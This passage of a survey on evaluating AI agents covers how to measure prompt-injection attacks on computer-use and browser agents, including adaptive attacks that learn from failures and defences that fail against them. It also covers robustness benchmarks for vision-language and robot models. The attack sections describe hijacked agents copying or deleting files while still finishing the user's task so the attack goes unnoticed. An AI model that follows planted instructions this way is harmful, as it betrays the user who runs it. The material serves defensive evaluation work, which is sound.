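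These rates are higher than a typical sample would give, because the 50 tasks were the ones on which attacks had worked best in the earlier experiments. The table also shows that a more capable model is not necessarily more vulnerable, since Opus 4.6 was the most capable of the four and the least likely to follow the text. *AgentHijack* found a similar result on a small scale. The larger Qwen3.5-9B was less vulnerable than Qwen3.5-4B at every stage, though the search may just have worked less well on the larger model.

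Another way to deal with ability is to remove it from the test. *ceLLMate* (2025) describes a defence that restricts what a browser agent may do, whatever its model decides. In a rerun of *WASP*, final attack success was below 17% for o1 and below 7% for the other models, too low to test the defence well. The developers therefore replaced the misled agent with 12 scripts that carried out the attacker's goals directly, and the defence blocked all 12. This tests the defence against an agent that the attacker fully controls, but it can't show how often an attacker would gain that control.

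### Which stage to count

The environment-stage rate is the right measure of the damage a particular agent would do in its current form. It is a poor forecast of future damage, because a developer can swap in a better model or a more forgiving parser without making the agent harder to mislead. To forecast damage, the tester needs the share of cases in which the agent follows the attacker after encountering the attack. Liao and colleagues measured this more directly by starting the agent on the page with the planted text. The attack success rate against Sonnet 3.7 on the 50 tasks was 100% from that page and 50% from the beginning of the task.

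A high text-stage rate may never lead to harm. If a shopping agent's parser accepts only clicks and searches, a terminal command in the model's reply will not run. The same model would be dangerous behind a parser with terminal access, so the text-stage rate is useful mainly to people who build other agents on that model.

The text-stage rate also depends on how strictly the tester matches text. *AgentHijack* requires the whole command. *MIRAGE* (2026), which attacks web agents, accepts any sentence that names the intended action and button or whose similarity to the target sentence reaches a threshold of 0.85. That threshold was chosen because other values widened the gap between the text-stage rate and the action-stage rate, so the two rates agree partly because of the choice of threshold. Because the matching rules differ, the text-stage rates of the two studies aren't comparable.

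Some evaluations deliberately count an early stage of an attack as a success. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts any diversion from the user's task, "erring on the side of caution". This rule is sensible for testing a defence meant to prevent all diversion, but it overstates the harm done. Other evaluations report several stages. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) separately reports reaching the attacker's page, interacting with it and completing the attacker's goal.

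The share of attacks lost between stages depends on the attacker's goal as well as on the agent. When Han and colleagues attacked agents on shopping, booking and similar websites, the agent clicked the attacker's item in 90.0% of 1,710 tasks and completed the purchase or booking in 86.9%. Buying the wrong product takes the same steps as buying the right one, and the researchers used only tasks that the agent had completed without an attack. Most of the remaining failures came from page-loading errors, pop-ups and login requirements. In *AgentHijack*, by contrast, the attacker's command was a separate job that the agent had to fit into its work, and most attacks that reached the action stage failed there.

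### Files and logs, or another model's judgement

A program can verify the environment stage by reading the machine's state, for example whether a file exists, a setting has changed or a service has stopped. Diversion leaves no such fixed trace, so *WASP* and *RedTeamCUA* use programs to check whether the attacker's goal was achieved, and a language model, GPT-4o, to judge from the agent's record whether the agent strayed or tried to.

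State checks tend to be more accurate than model judges where both are possible. *OpenComputer* compared both methods with human verdicts on 120 completed desktop tasks. The programmed checks agreed with the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the model judge agreed on 95. The judge worked from the agent's record and selected screenshots, in which a serious mistake can be tiny, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two.

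Programs that check state have bugs too. In 450 trial runs of easier tasks, the team traced 76 disagreements between the checks and a reference evaluation to errors in the checks. The checks agreed with people on 85.2% of the 120 tasks before repairs, only six points better than the model judge, and on 94.1% afterwards. Rule-based checks can also be too narrow. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes a review of 1,302 web-agent runs in which such checks under-reported the agents' success. A check for an attack could similarly miss a stolen file by looking in one folder when the agent had put it in another.

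Model judges vary widely in accuracy. In *SynChain* (2026), a judge that decided from logs and files whether an attack had been carried out agreed with people on 96 of 100 runs, and all four errors were false alarms. In *PROBE* (2026), a judge that decided whether agents had broken a policy flagged 159 of 207 cases, but only 38 of those flags were right. People flagged 42 cases. The difference is probably due to the question, since it is easier to tell whether a command ran than whether an action was permissible. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. The judges in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* agreed with themselves on 98.2% of repeated verdicts but with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2%.

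False alarms matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose an attack succeeds in 2% of runs, and a judge flags all of these but also 5% of the harmless runs. The reported rate will be about 7%, more than three times the true one. The attack can also mislead a judge that reads the attacked page, which is why Liao and colleagues didn't rely on one for their success rate.

Outside the laboratory, a state check may not be available. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that benchmarks inspect the environment with privileges that a deployed system may lack. A company can't open a supplier's database to confirm that its agent placed the right order, so it may have to use a judge. According to the same paper, a judge is most useful when it reads evidence that the agent did not use.

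### Whether the user's own task must also finish

An attack can succeed without disrupting the user's task. In one *AgentHijack* run, the agent opened a terminal, copied the target file to the attacker's folder, and then went back to installing the software. Liao and colleagues tested OpenAI's computer-use agent Operator and Sonnet 3.7 on 50 tasks run from the start. Whenever the attack succeeded, the agent also finished the user's task, so a user who looked only at the result would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

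A tester could therefore require both outcomes and count only attacks that the user would probably not notice. This measures stealth, but it excludes equally harmful cases where the agent deletes the user's files and then stops. The measure also depends on how long the agent may run. When Liao and colleagues started agents on the attacked page and allowed them only 10 steps, some used up their steps on the attacker's task and left the user's unfinished. *AgentHijack* avoids both problems by recording the user's task separately and leaving it out of the attack success rates.

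Judging a defence requires measuring how often the agent completes the user's task, because an agent that does nothing can't be hijacked. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) compares two designs that keep untrusted screen content away from the model that plans the actions. On the paper's adapted version of the *RedTeamCUA* tests, with the same underlying model, both designs had an attack success rate of zero, but one completed 86.2% of tasks and the other 18.5%.

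The rule for unfinished runs can make a defence look better than it is. *Heads of Security* (2026) limits the length of each run when testing defences, and counts both the user's task and the attacker's as failed if a run exceeds the limit. A defence that made the agent produce needless text until it hit the limit would lower the attack success rate without making the model harder to mislead. The harm would show only in a lower completion rate for users' tasks.

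## Testing ordinary degradation across tasks and input types

Nobody attacks most of the photos that a site manager uploads, but rain, dusk and a shaking hand still spoil some of them. The manager may also mistype the question, or a camera may stop working. Testers usually measure robustness to such accidents as an average. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VisMoDAI*, define the corruption robustness of a model F as

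$$
\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(F(c(x))=y\big)\Big]
$$

Here x is an input with the correct answer y, drawn from a dataset D, and c is a corruption such as fog, drawn from a collection C as often as it occurs in the real world. The bracketed term is the model's accuracy under one corruption. Unlike in robust accuracy, a corruption that makes every answer wrong lowers the average only in proportion to its frequency. Testers rarely know these frequencies, so they tend to weight all corruptions equally.

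### Forty-nine ways to spoil a picture

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open VLMs from four families (Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma) on 49 kinds of image change. Of these, 42, including fog, noise, compression and rotation, come in three strengths. The other seven, such as mirroring the image, are either on or off, which gives 42 × 3 + 7 = 133 settings. Each model answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a general test of perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has harder exam-style questions with ten options. It answered every question under each setting, with the clean image, and with no image.

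The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, that some of the changes caused across the nine models that answered directly. The other two models reason at length before answering.

| Change to the image | Loss on MMBench (points) | Loss on MMMU-Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Enlargement, strongest setting | 30.7 | 8.7 |
| Elastic warping, strongest setting | 25.3 | 8.6 |
| Upside-down image | 10.3 | 4.2 |
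| Inverted colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Glass blur, mildest setting | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Mirror image | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |

These losses correspond poorly to how bad a picture looks to a person. The strongest darkening lowered scores by only 1.6 points on MMBench, and the heaviest JPEG compression lowered them by less than one point for the Qwen and InternVL families. Mild glass blur, which imitates frosted glass, lowered scores by 8.1 points. Saxena and colleagues conclude that VLMs tolerate changes of brightness and colour but not distorted shapes. They suspect the cause is the vision encoder, which cuts the image into patches and may fail to recognise patches whose contents have shifted.

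Enlargement's place at the top of the list is surprising, because enlarging a picture smoothly removes nothing from it. The loss probably depends on the next step, when software crops or shrinks the enlarged picture to fit the model, so a tester should inspect the image that the model finally receives. Glass blur also gave an odd result, because it did less damage as its strength rose. The Qwen models lost 7.0 points at the weakest setting, 5.6 at the middle one and 4.1 at the strongest. Glass blur is usually made by scrambling neighbouring pixels and then smoothing the result. The three settings differ in the amount of smoothing, which may hide the scrambling.

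Saxena and colleagues found that a stronger setting of the same corruption lowered accuracy less than a weaker one in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. They argue that these reversals are real because they fixed the random seeds. Fixed seeds make a run repeatable, but a different sample of 532 questions could still reverse a small difference. On MMMU-Pro, a typical medium-strength corruption changed 3.2% of answers from right to wrong and 2.3% from wrong to right, so the standard error of the accuracy change is about one point. About 61% of the accuracy losses on that benchmark were one point or less, so many of its reversals are probably noise.

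MMMU-Pro looks like the safer benchmark in the table, but the models had less to lose on it. Removing the image altogether cost them 46.7 points on MMBench and only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where they could often answer from the text. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide the loss under a corruption by the loss from having no image:

$$
\text{relative corruption error} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy under corruption}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy without the image}}
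$$

By this measure, the strongest enlargement removed 65.6% of the image's value on MMBench and 72.9% on MMMU-Pro. Mild glass blur removed about 17% and 45%, respectively.

The measure is unstable when the image adds little to the score. Qwen3-VL-4B beat its clean score in 74% of the MMMU-Pro settings, and Saxena and colleagues take this as evidence that it hardly uses the images. But its average gain was about half a point, or two or three questions, and all 133 comparisons use the same clean score. A clean run that scored slightly low by chance would produce the same pattern.

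A model that makes more use of the image can also look more fragile. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.0% on clean MMMU-Pro questions, against 35.2% for the version that answers directly. Its worst loss under degradation was 23.1 points, against 9.0 for the direct version.

### Spoiling the image, the question or both

VLM-RobustBench does not address this question. In *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026) changed the text as well as the images. They use "modality sensitivity" to mean how easily a model fails when the image, the text or both get worse, taking into account how large a change it takes to cause the failure. The models they tested had to draw boxes around named objects.

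For each picture, a program searched through combinations of 12 image changes, such as blur, snow and covered patches, and eight text changes, such as typos, synonyms, sound-alike words and irrelevant text around the request. It kept the variants that did the most harm with the smallest change, altered them and tried again, up to 5,050 times per picture. The researchers ran separate searches that changed only the image, only the text, or both. They used only pictures for which the model's boxes were good before any changes.

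The table gives the failure rates on pictures with several objects of one kind, such as a group of workers. A failure means that the model's boxes overlapped the true ones by 0.25 or less, or that it returned no boxes.

| Model | Pictures tested | Image changed (%) | Text changed (%) | Both changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 94 | 9.6 | 81.9 | 74.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 42 | 83.3 | 92.9 | 90.5 |
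| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 12 | 50.0 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| Kimi-VL | 13 | 15.4 | 0.0 | 15.4 |

Qwen and InternVL were about equally fragile when only the request was reworded. When the image was changed, Qwen rarely failed and InternVL nearly always did. Weak localisation may partly explain InternVL's result, because it had already failed on 58 of the 100 clean pictures and may have only just passed on others. Kimi's low failure rates leave out replies that the parser could not read. Counting those replies as failures raises the rates to between 69% and 92%, so Kimi's main problem was the format of its answers.

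Changing both inputs seldom produced more failures than changing the text alone, but the failures took smaller text edits. For InternVL on these pictures, the text-only search altered the request by an average of 0.324 on a scale from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (completely rewritten). When the search could also alter the image, the average fell to 0.084. The image stayed about as similar to the original as in the image-only search. Joint searches needed significantly smaller text edits in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and picture type. These averages include some runs in which the boxes stayed acceptable, so they only approximate the smallest change that makes a model fail.

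Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026) offer a plausible explanation in *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*. When image and text carry the same information, either can make up for damage to the other, as when a photo of a skunk shows that "sknuks" is a typing error. They added captions to the training text so that more of the information appeared twice, which reduced errors caused by the image by up to 38.3%. Damaging both inputs at once removes this protection. Relying on the text can also cause errors, as happened when models trusted the false detector reports over a clear photo.

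The search makes these failure rates much higher than users would see in ordinary work, and some of the altered inputs were no longer fair tests. One sound-alike change turns "elephant" into "ella font". Weissl and colleagues had people judge a sample of the test cases, and the judges accepted 60% to 76% as clear enough to attempt, depending on the model. Of the cases where Qwen had failed, they rejected 21.6% because the request was unclear, so Qwen's apparent sensitivity to text is partly a reasonable response to unclear requests. But on the accepted cases, people's boxes were still about twice as accurate as Qwen's.

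An input can also be missing altogether. McKinzie, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness in Multimodal Learning*, trained models on some combination of video, sound and text, tested them on every other combination, and reported the average and the worst score. The no-image run in VLM-RobustBench is a simple test of the same kind.

### A system that also acts

A robot has more inputs to lose than a VLM, and its outputs can fail too. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven vision-language-action models, which take camera images, an instruction and usually the robot's readings of its own position, and produce movement commands. The models controlled a simulated robot arm on 40 household tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer. Chen and colleagues applied 22 perturbations one at a time, at three severities, with five random starts per task. That makes 13,200 disturbed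 runs per model, plus 200 clean ones. Their retention ratio is

$$
RR = \frac{\text{success rate under perturbation}}{\text{clean success rate}}
$$

The model π0.5, for example, completed 97.0% of clean runs and 62.7% of disturbed ones, so it retained 64.6% of its clean score. This was the highest ratio of the seven models, and UniVLA's was the lowest at 50.2%. The ratio is meaningful only when the clean score is reasonable. *BRUCE* (2026), a corruption benchmark for science questions, reports a clean accuracy of zero for Claude Opus 4.7 on one set of multiple-choice chemistry questions, so the ratio cannot be calculated. The paper attributes the zero to difficulty, but guessing would normally score above zero, so the answer format may be the cause.

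The next table averages the ratio over the seven models for each part of the robot's pipeline.

| Part of the pipeline | Number of perturbations | Examples | Performance retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 2 | Extra objects, changed friction | 73.8 |
| Action | 3 | Delayed or dropped commands | 60.8 |
| Language | 4 | Typos, vague or distracting instructions | 56.4 |
| Vision | 10 | Blur, shadow, a covered lens | 55.4 |
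| Body sensing | 3 | Wrong or missing position readings | 54.0 |

The ranking of input types depends heavily on which perturbations the benchmark includes. Noise in the gripper-position reading left the models with 39.1% of their performance. Without that perturbation, the body-sensing average would be about 61.5%, and body sensing would move from last place to second.

The models also had different weak points, which the averages don't show. UniVLA was weakest in vision, at 39.5%, and retained just 2.3% of its performance under motion blur. AVA-VLA was weakest in body sensing, at 41.9%. OpenVLA-OFT handled most changes of wording, retaining about 65%, but it fell to 0.4% when the instruction included irrelevant clauses, and it failed almost completely even at the mildest setting, which added only one.

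CogACT and TBD-VLA have similar averages, with clean success rates of 94.0% and 95.5% and retention ratios of 62.1% and 62.3%. When position readings went missing, CogACT's retention ratio was 70.9% and TBD-VLA's was 37.7%. At the strongest setting, with no readings at all, TBD-VLA succeeded in about one run out of 200, while CogACT did roughly as well as at the mild setting. CogACT is therefore the better choice for robots with unreliable joint sensors, although TBD-VLA has a slightly higher overall score.

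### Why severity levels do not match across inputs

LIBERO-MOR numbers the settings of each perturbation 1 to 3, but the numbers only rank settings within that perturbation. At level 2, a mask covers 20% of the image, the instruction has two distracting clauses, the gripper's position reading is typically off by 3 centimetres, and commands arrive three steps late. These amounts have no common unit, so they can't be treated as equal. The models retained less under vision changes (55.4%) than under language changes (56.4%), but that order depends on Chen and colleagues' settings as well as on the models, and a milder mask could reverse it.

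The levels can differ in the type of error as well as the amount. For missing position readings, level 1 replaces a tenth with the previous value, while level 2 replaces half with zero. The previous value is nearly right, but a zero may indicate a completely different position for the robot's arm.

The same setting can also have different effects in different benchmarks. VLM-RobustBench and LIBERO-MOR both use motion blur of 5, 9 and 15 pixels, but 15 pixels is a much larger share of a small camera frame than of a large photo. Weissl and colleagues give the image and the text the same total perturbation budget, but warn that equal amounts of this budget do not represent equal changes. Their text setting starts from a 10% chance of altering a word, so even a weak text change can be noticeable.

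To put corruptions on a common scale, a tester could adjust each one until human success fell by the same amount, say 5%, and compare models at those settings. This would require many judges, since those in Weissl and colleagues' study agreed only slightly on which cases were clear enough to attempt. It would not work for joint readings, which people do not use, so a tester could base those corruptions on the error rates of real sensors instead.

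### When a harmless change alters the right answer

Some phone cameras save selfies as mirror images. A mirrored photo of a building site still shows four helmets, but a worker who stood to the left of the crane now stands to the right of it, and the lettering on a warning sign runs backwards. Whether the change is harmless depends on the question. For a transformation T, a correct test checks

$$
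f(T(x)) = y_T
$$

where $y_T$ is the right answer for the transformed image. When the task is to name an object, $y_T$ equals the original answer y. When the task is to judge left and right, the mirror swaps the two.

Saxena and colleagues kept the original answers as the correct ones after every change. The 6.9 points lost to mirroring and the 10.1 lost to inverted colours therefore combine misreadings with correct readings that were marked wrong. For example, a model that calls an inverted red helmet cyan has described the altered picture correctly. Saxena and colleagues also recommend training on flipped images, but this would teach a model that left and right are interchangeable unless the trainer also updates the answers.

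The same problem affects instructions. One LIBERO task is to put the white mug on the left plate and the yellow and white mug on the right plate. The strongest "ambiguous instruction" setting removes descriptive words and spatial relations with a probability of 92%, so the instruction can fail to specify which plate is meant. The benchmark still checks for the original arrangement, so a robot that makes a sensible guess will often fail. The same setting may do no harm to the instruction "put the bowl on the plate".

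Testers can avoid some of these errors by changing the reference answer along with the input. Schiappa, Azad and colleagues, in *Robustness Analysis on Foundational Segmentation Models*, generated a new reference outline for each corrupted picture, so the correct outline of a person rotates with the photo. Weissl and colleagues ignored the name a model gave to each box, because a synonym in the request can legitimately change it. For free-form questions, testers have to check the items one by one or drop the transformation for every type of question whose answer it could change.

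### Whether a robust encoder stays robust on other tasks

Testing an encoder on image classification takes little compute, but the evidence suggests that the results carry over only in part to the detectors, segmenters and VLMs that developers build on the same encoder. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, attacked vision encoders used for classification, segmentation and depth estimation (judging how far away each point in a picture is). The best available methods of hardening an encoder, which other researchers had tested only on classification, made performance on the other tasks significantly worse, both on clean images and under attack.

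That study concerns deliberate attacks, whereas *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models on inputs that are difficult without any pixel-level tampering, including photos that earlier classifiers had got wrong, objects with misleading labels stuck on them, and generated pictures of animals in odd scenes. CLIP encoders hardened against pixel attacks often did worse than standard CLIP. They classified only 34.2% of the difficult photos and 31.6% of the mislabelled objects correctly, although their scores on ordinary photos were comparable. Hardening the encoder against attackers could therefore make the helmet system less accurate on difficult images whose pixels nobody has altered.

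Some of the ranking held across tasks. SigLIP 2, a newer family of encoders, was the most robust overall in classification, segmentation and question answering. The question-answering comparison is less reliable because Jia and colleagues attached different language components to different encoders, so they compared whole systems rather than encoders alone. SigLIP 2 was also trained with newer methods and data, and the other families might catch up with the same training.

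The same type of encoder can give different results even on closely related tasks. Schiappa and colleagues applied 17 corruptions at five strengths and measured retained performance, as LIBERO-MOR does. On the COCO photo collection, the segmentation model Mask2Former with a large Swin encoder retained 81% of its score when outlining individual objects and 92% when labeling regions by type. On another collection, ADE20K, the order reversed, with 92% for individual objects and 87% for regions. The gap between tasks was larger in the attacks by Hu and colleagues, which hurt detectors far more than question-answering models. A classification test can help a developer discard an encoder that fails badly, but it can't replace a test of the detector or VLM that the chain will use.

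## Testing against attackers who adapt

Attackers, unlike natural disturbances such as fog, can change their approach when a developer improves a system. Many tests of defences against prompt injection nevertheless run a fixed list of attacks, not tailored to the defence, and report how many succeed. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the input with knowledge of the defence, or revises it after observing how the defence responds. A defence that blocks every attack on the fixed list can still fail against an adaptive attack.

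### Why fixed attacks overstate robustness

A filter that blocks any web page containing one of fifty known hostile sentences will score perfectly on a test made of those fifty, but an attacker can defeat it by writing a new one. For this reason, *AgentDojo* (2024), a framework for testing prompt injection against agents that use tools, lets testers add new attacks. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that an attacker can try any method and needs only one to work.

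Attacks adapted to a defence can succeed far more often than a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attacks on 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks used general search methods, such as gradient descent and human-guided exploration, tuned to each defence. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap on a small model, Qwen3-4B, where defences that did well against AgentDojo's built-in attacks had attack success rates of up to 50.0% under adaptive attack. Because the gap varies this much, a tester can't correct a score from a fixed list of attacks by a standard factor.

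Training a model on known attacks has a similar weakness. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that such a model may fail against new attacks even in the same scenario, because handwritten examples are not varied enough.

### Setting up the search

Before an adaptive test, the tester decides what the attacker knows about the defence, what feedback it receives after each attempt, how many attempts it gets and when the search stops. Two studies from 2026 ran such tests on agents that work from screenshots, with a language model as the attacker. AdaptiveVPI, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of web-agent defences, attacks through a pop-up on a page that the agent visits. In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues used one comment on a forum page to attack agents that operate a whole computer.

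| Choice | AdaptiveVPI | SIR |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | How the defence works, but not its code or weights | Where the comment will appear, but not the agent's weights or system prompt |
| Feedback after an attempt | The defence's report, or the agent's replies and actions | The agent's screens, actions and visible reasoning, and whether the attack worked |
| Attempts allowed | 10 per page and defence | 10 per case |
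| Search stops early when | The agent does what the attacker wants before any alarm | One run completes both the attacker's goal and the user's task |
| Reported rate | Success of the chosen page in three new runs | Share of cases in which any attempt succeeded |

SIR's reported rate describes a persistent attacker, while AdaptiveVPI's describes a single visit to a prepared page. Suppose an attack works on one visit in five. SIR's rule would count the case as a success about 89% of the time, because only one of ten tries has to work. AdaptiveVPI's search would probably find the same attack, but each of its three new runs would have only about a 20% chance of success.

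### Pop-ups revised against each defence

AdaptiveVPI has 360 attack pages, 180 for agents that receive only screenshots and 180 for agents that also receive a list of the page's interactive elements, taken from its code. Each set of 180 combines ten websites, six pop-ups and three attacker goals: getting the agent to download a file, type into a false sign-in page or grant a permission. The pop-ups resemble ordinary notices, and the screenshot doesn't show where their buttons lead. Zhang and colleagues tested the screenshot-only agents with 10 defence set-ups and the others with 11. The defences include detectors that inspect the page, a guard that checks each proposed action against the user's task, and warnings or examples in the agent's instructions.

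Zhang and colleagues call their three levels of success diversion (reaching the attacker's page), engagement (interacting with it) and compromise (doing what the attacker wants). The table averages the published rates over the defence set-ups. The compromise rate can exceed the engagement rate because it also covers the download cases, which have no attacker's page to reach.

| Agent receives | Attack | Diversion (%) | Engagement (%) | Compromise (%) |
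|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots only | Fixed | 85.9 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Screenshots only | Adapted | 95.9 | 95.1 | 91.9 |
| Screenshots and page elements | Fixed | 91.6 | 76.8 | 81.4 |
| Screenshots and page elements | Adapted | 97.9 | 90.7 | 92.0 |

The adapted attacks compromised the two agents in an average of 91.87% and 91.99% of runs, compared with 92.0% and 89.3% for the fixed pages without any defence. On average, therefore, the defences gave no protection against an attacker who adapted. But most of them had already failed against the fixed attacks, and adaptation raised the average compromise rates by only about 14 and 11 points. For the agent that receives only screenshots, seven of the ten set-ups let through more than 91% of the fixed attacks. The high average is therefore due more to the design of the pop-ups than to the search.

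The search made the most difference against the few defences that had worked: SnapGuard, a detector that analyses the screenshot; DeAction, which guards actions; and In-Context Defense, which gives the agent examples of cautious reasoning.

| Defence | Screenshots only, fixed (%) | Screenshots only, adapted (%) | With page elements, fixed (%) | With page elements, adapted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
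| SnapGuard | 24.3 | 78.3 | 15.9 | 80.6 |
| DeAction | 60.9 | 88.3 | 70.4 | 74.1 |
| In-Context Defense | 36.9 | 69.8 | 90.9 | 95.2 |

Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from a check on the screenshot's visual complexity, which has little to do with whether a request is hostile. Under the fixed attacks, the agent that receives only screenshots reached the attacker's page in 76.7% of the runs that had one, but SnapGuard kept it from ever interacting with the page. After the attackers adapted, the agent interacted with the page in 83.3% of runs.

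DeAction held up best for the agent with page elements, but it raised false alarms in 43 of that agent's 60 runs on harmless pages.

Even when the attacker does not search for new attacks, how well a defence appears to work can depend on which fixed list of attacks is used. Two versions of the detector WARD cut the compromise rate to zero for the agent with page elements on an older set of pop-ups that openly state the malicious task. On AdaptiveVPI's fixed pages, the compromise rates with the same detectors were 88.7% and 87.0%.

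Zhang and colleagues also let the defender adapt by retraining the larger WARD detector on their own attack pages. Compromise fell to zero for both agents, but false alarms on legitimate pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the agent that receives only screenshots and to 76.7% for the other. The starting compromise rates were those of the fixed pages, so the zeros don't show how the retrained detector would perform against an attacker who begins a new search against it.

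Both agents and the attacker ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The absolute rates may be much lower for leading commercial models, and a stronger attacker or a longer search might raise them. Zhang and colleagues say their rates are not upper limits.

### Learning from failed attempts

Xiong and colleagues ran SIR against commercial models on 50 cases drawn at random from the *RedTeamCUA* benchmark. Each case had a user's task and an attacker's goal, such as deleting a file or sending out private data. When an attempt failed, another model read a record of the run, identified what had stopped the attack, and added a general lesson to a library that the attacker could use on every later case.

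The table gives joint success, meaning that the same run completed both the attacker's goal and the user's task. The fixed text comes from the benchmark, and each case received it once.

| Agent's model | Fixed text, one run (%) | Up to 10 attempts, no lessons (%) | Up to 10 attempts, with lessons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 34 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 28 |

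Gemini 3.5 Flash looks immune and Opus 4.8 nearly immune when tested only with the fixed text, but SIR succeeded in about a quarter of the cases on each. SIR had up to ten attempts, however, so the results aren't directly comparable. Xiong and colleagues argue that repeating the fixed text would only reproduce the same injection. But an agent can respond differently to the same text, and Liao and colleagues had found noticeably higher success on this benchmark when they counted an attack as successful if any one of three runs succeeded. Some of SIR's gain over the fixed text may therefore come from its extra attempts.

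The last two columns have equal budgets, so the gain of 14 to 20 points between them is better evidence that learning from failures helps. With 50 cases per model, the figures are still rough. The 95% confidence interval is 14% to 37% for Opus 4.8 and 18% to 42% for Gemini.

Xiong and colleagues then froze the library and tried it on 50 new cases with a different user task, allowing one attempt each. Attack success rose from 28% without the lessons to 48% with them on Opus 4.6, from 12% to 20% on Opus 4.8, and from 6% to 26% on Gemini. An attacker who has practised elsewhere may therefore need only one attempt at the real target. The new cases used the same forum and the same kind of comment, so the lessons may not carry over to other kinds of attack.

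### What an attempt budget means

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$
1-(1-p)^k
$$

An attack with a 10% chance of success per attempt has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Applying this calculation to an average rate usually gives too high a figure, because some cases are harder than others. If attacks succeed 20% of the time on half the cases and never on the other half, the average is still 10%, but ten attempts break only about 45% of the cases. If attacks always succeed on one case in ten and never on the rest, the share of cases broken stays at 10% however many attempts the attacker makes.

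In SIR's results on Opus 4.6, the attack broke 27 of the 50 cases. These successes took an average of 1.2 attempts, so at least 21 must have come on the first attempt. With a first-attempt rate of 42%, ten independent attempts would break more than 99% of cases, but the nine further attempts broke at most six more. An adaptive attacker can also do better than independent attempts would, since a lesson from one failure may make the next attempt more likely to succeed.

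Some developers publish results by number of attempts in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. The Opus 4.5 figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, as excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column applies the formula to the one-attempt rate.

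| Claude model | One attempt (%) | More attempts | Success (%) | Expected if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 10 | 33.6 | 38 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 100 | 63 | 99 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8 | 200 | 78.6 | over 99 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 15 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| Opus 5 | 0.2 | 15 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The formula is close for small budgets and far too high for large ones, as expected if some scenarios are much harder than others. Even so, a one-attempt rate is a poor guide to how a persistent attacker will fare. The rate for Opus 4.5 was about 13 times as high after 100 attempts as after one.

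Only the Opus 4.6 row specifically covers a graphical interface. The same model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Gray Swan, a security firm, produced the benchmark results for Opus 4.5, 4.8 and 5, but Anthropic lists the Opus 4.5 test as a tool-use test, while the later one tests indirect prompt injection. The drop from 33.6% to 2.0% may therefore partly reflect a change of test. On the later test, the best model from another company was Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts.

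The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 browser agents succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Opus 5 dates from July 2026, and Anthropic had released newer models by September.

An evaluation with an attack budget also has to state whether its success rate counts attempts or environments. In a browser test of Opus 4.5 with new safeguards, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported that 1.4% of all attacks succeeded. Its samples contained about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4% means roughly 30 to 45 successes. Those successes could all have come from one environment or been spread across more than 20. The 1.4% is therefore not comparable with the 63% above.

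### Cost, comparison and realism

Adaptive tests are expensive. Xiong and colleagues estimate that one pass over the 50 cases costs about $250 for Opus 4.8, so ten rounds could cost up to $2,500 in agent runs alone. AdaptiveVPI allows up to 37,800 search attempts across its 21 set-ups. A tester can avoid much of this expense by running fixed attacks first and searching only against the defences that withstand them. Using a library of lessons from earlier tests is also cheap, since it raised attack success with a single attempt per case.

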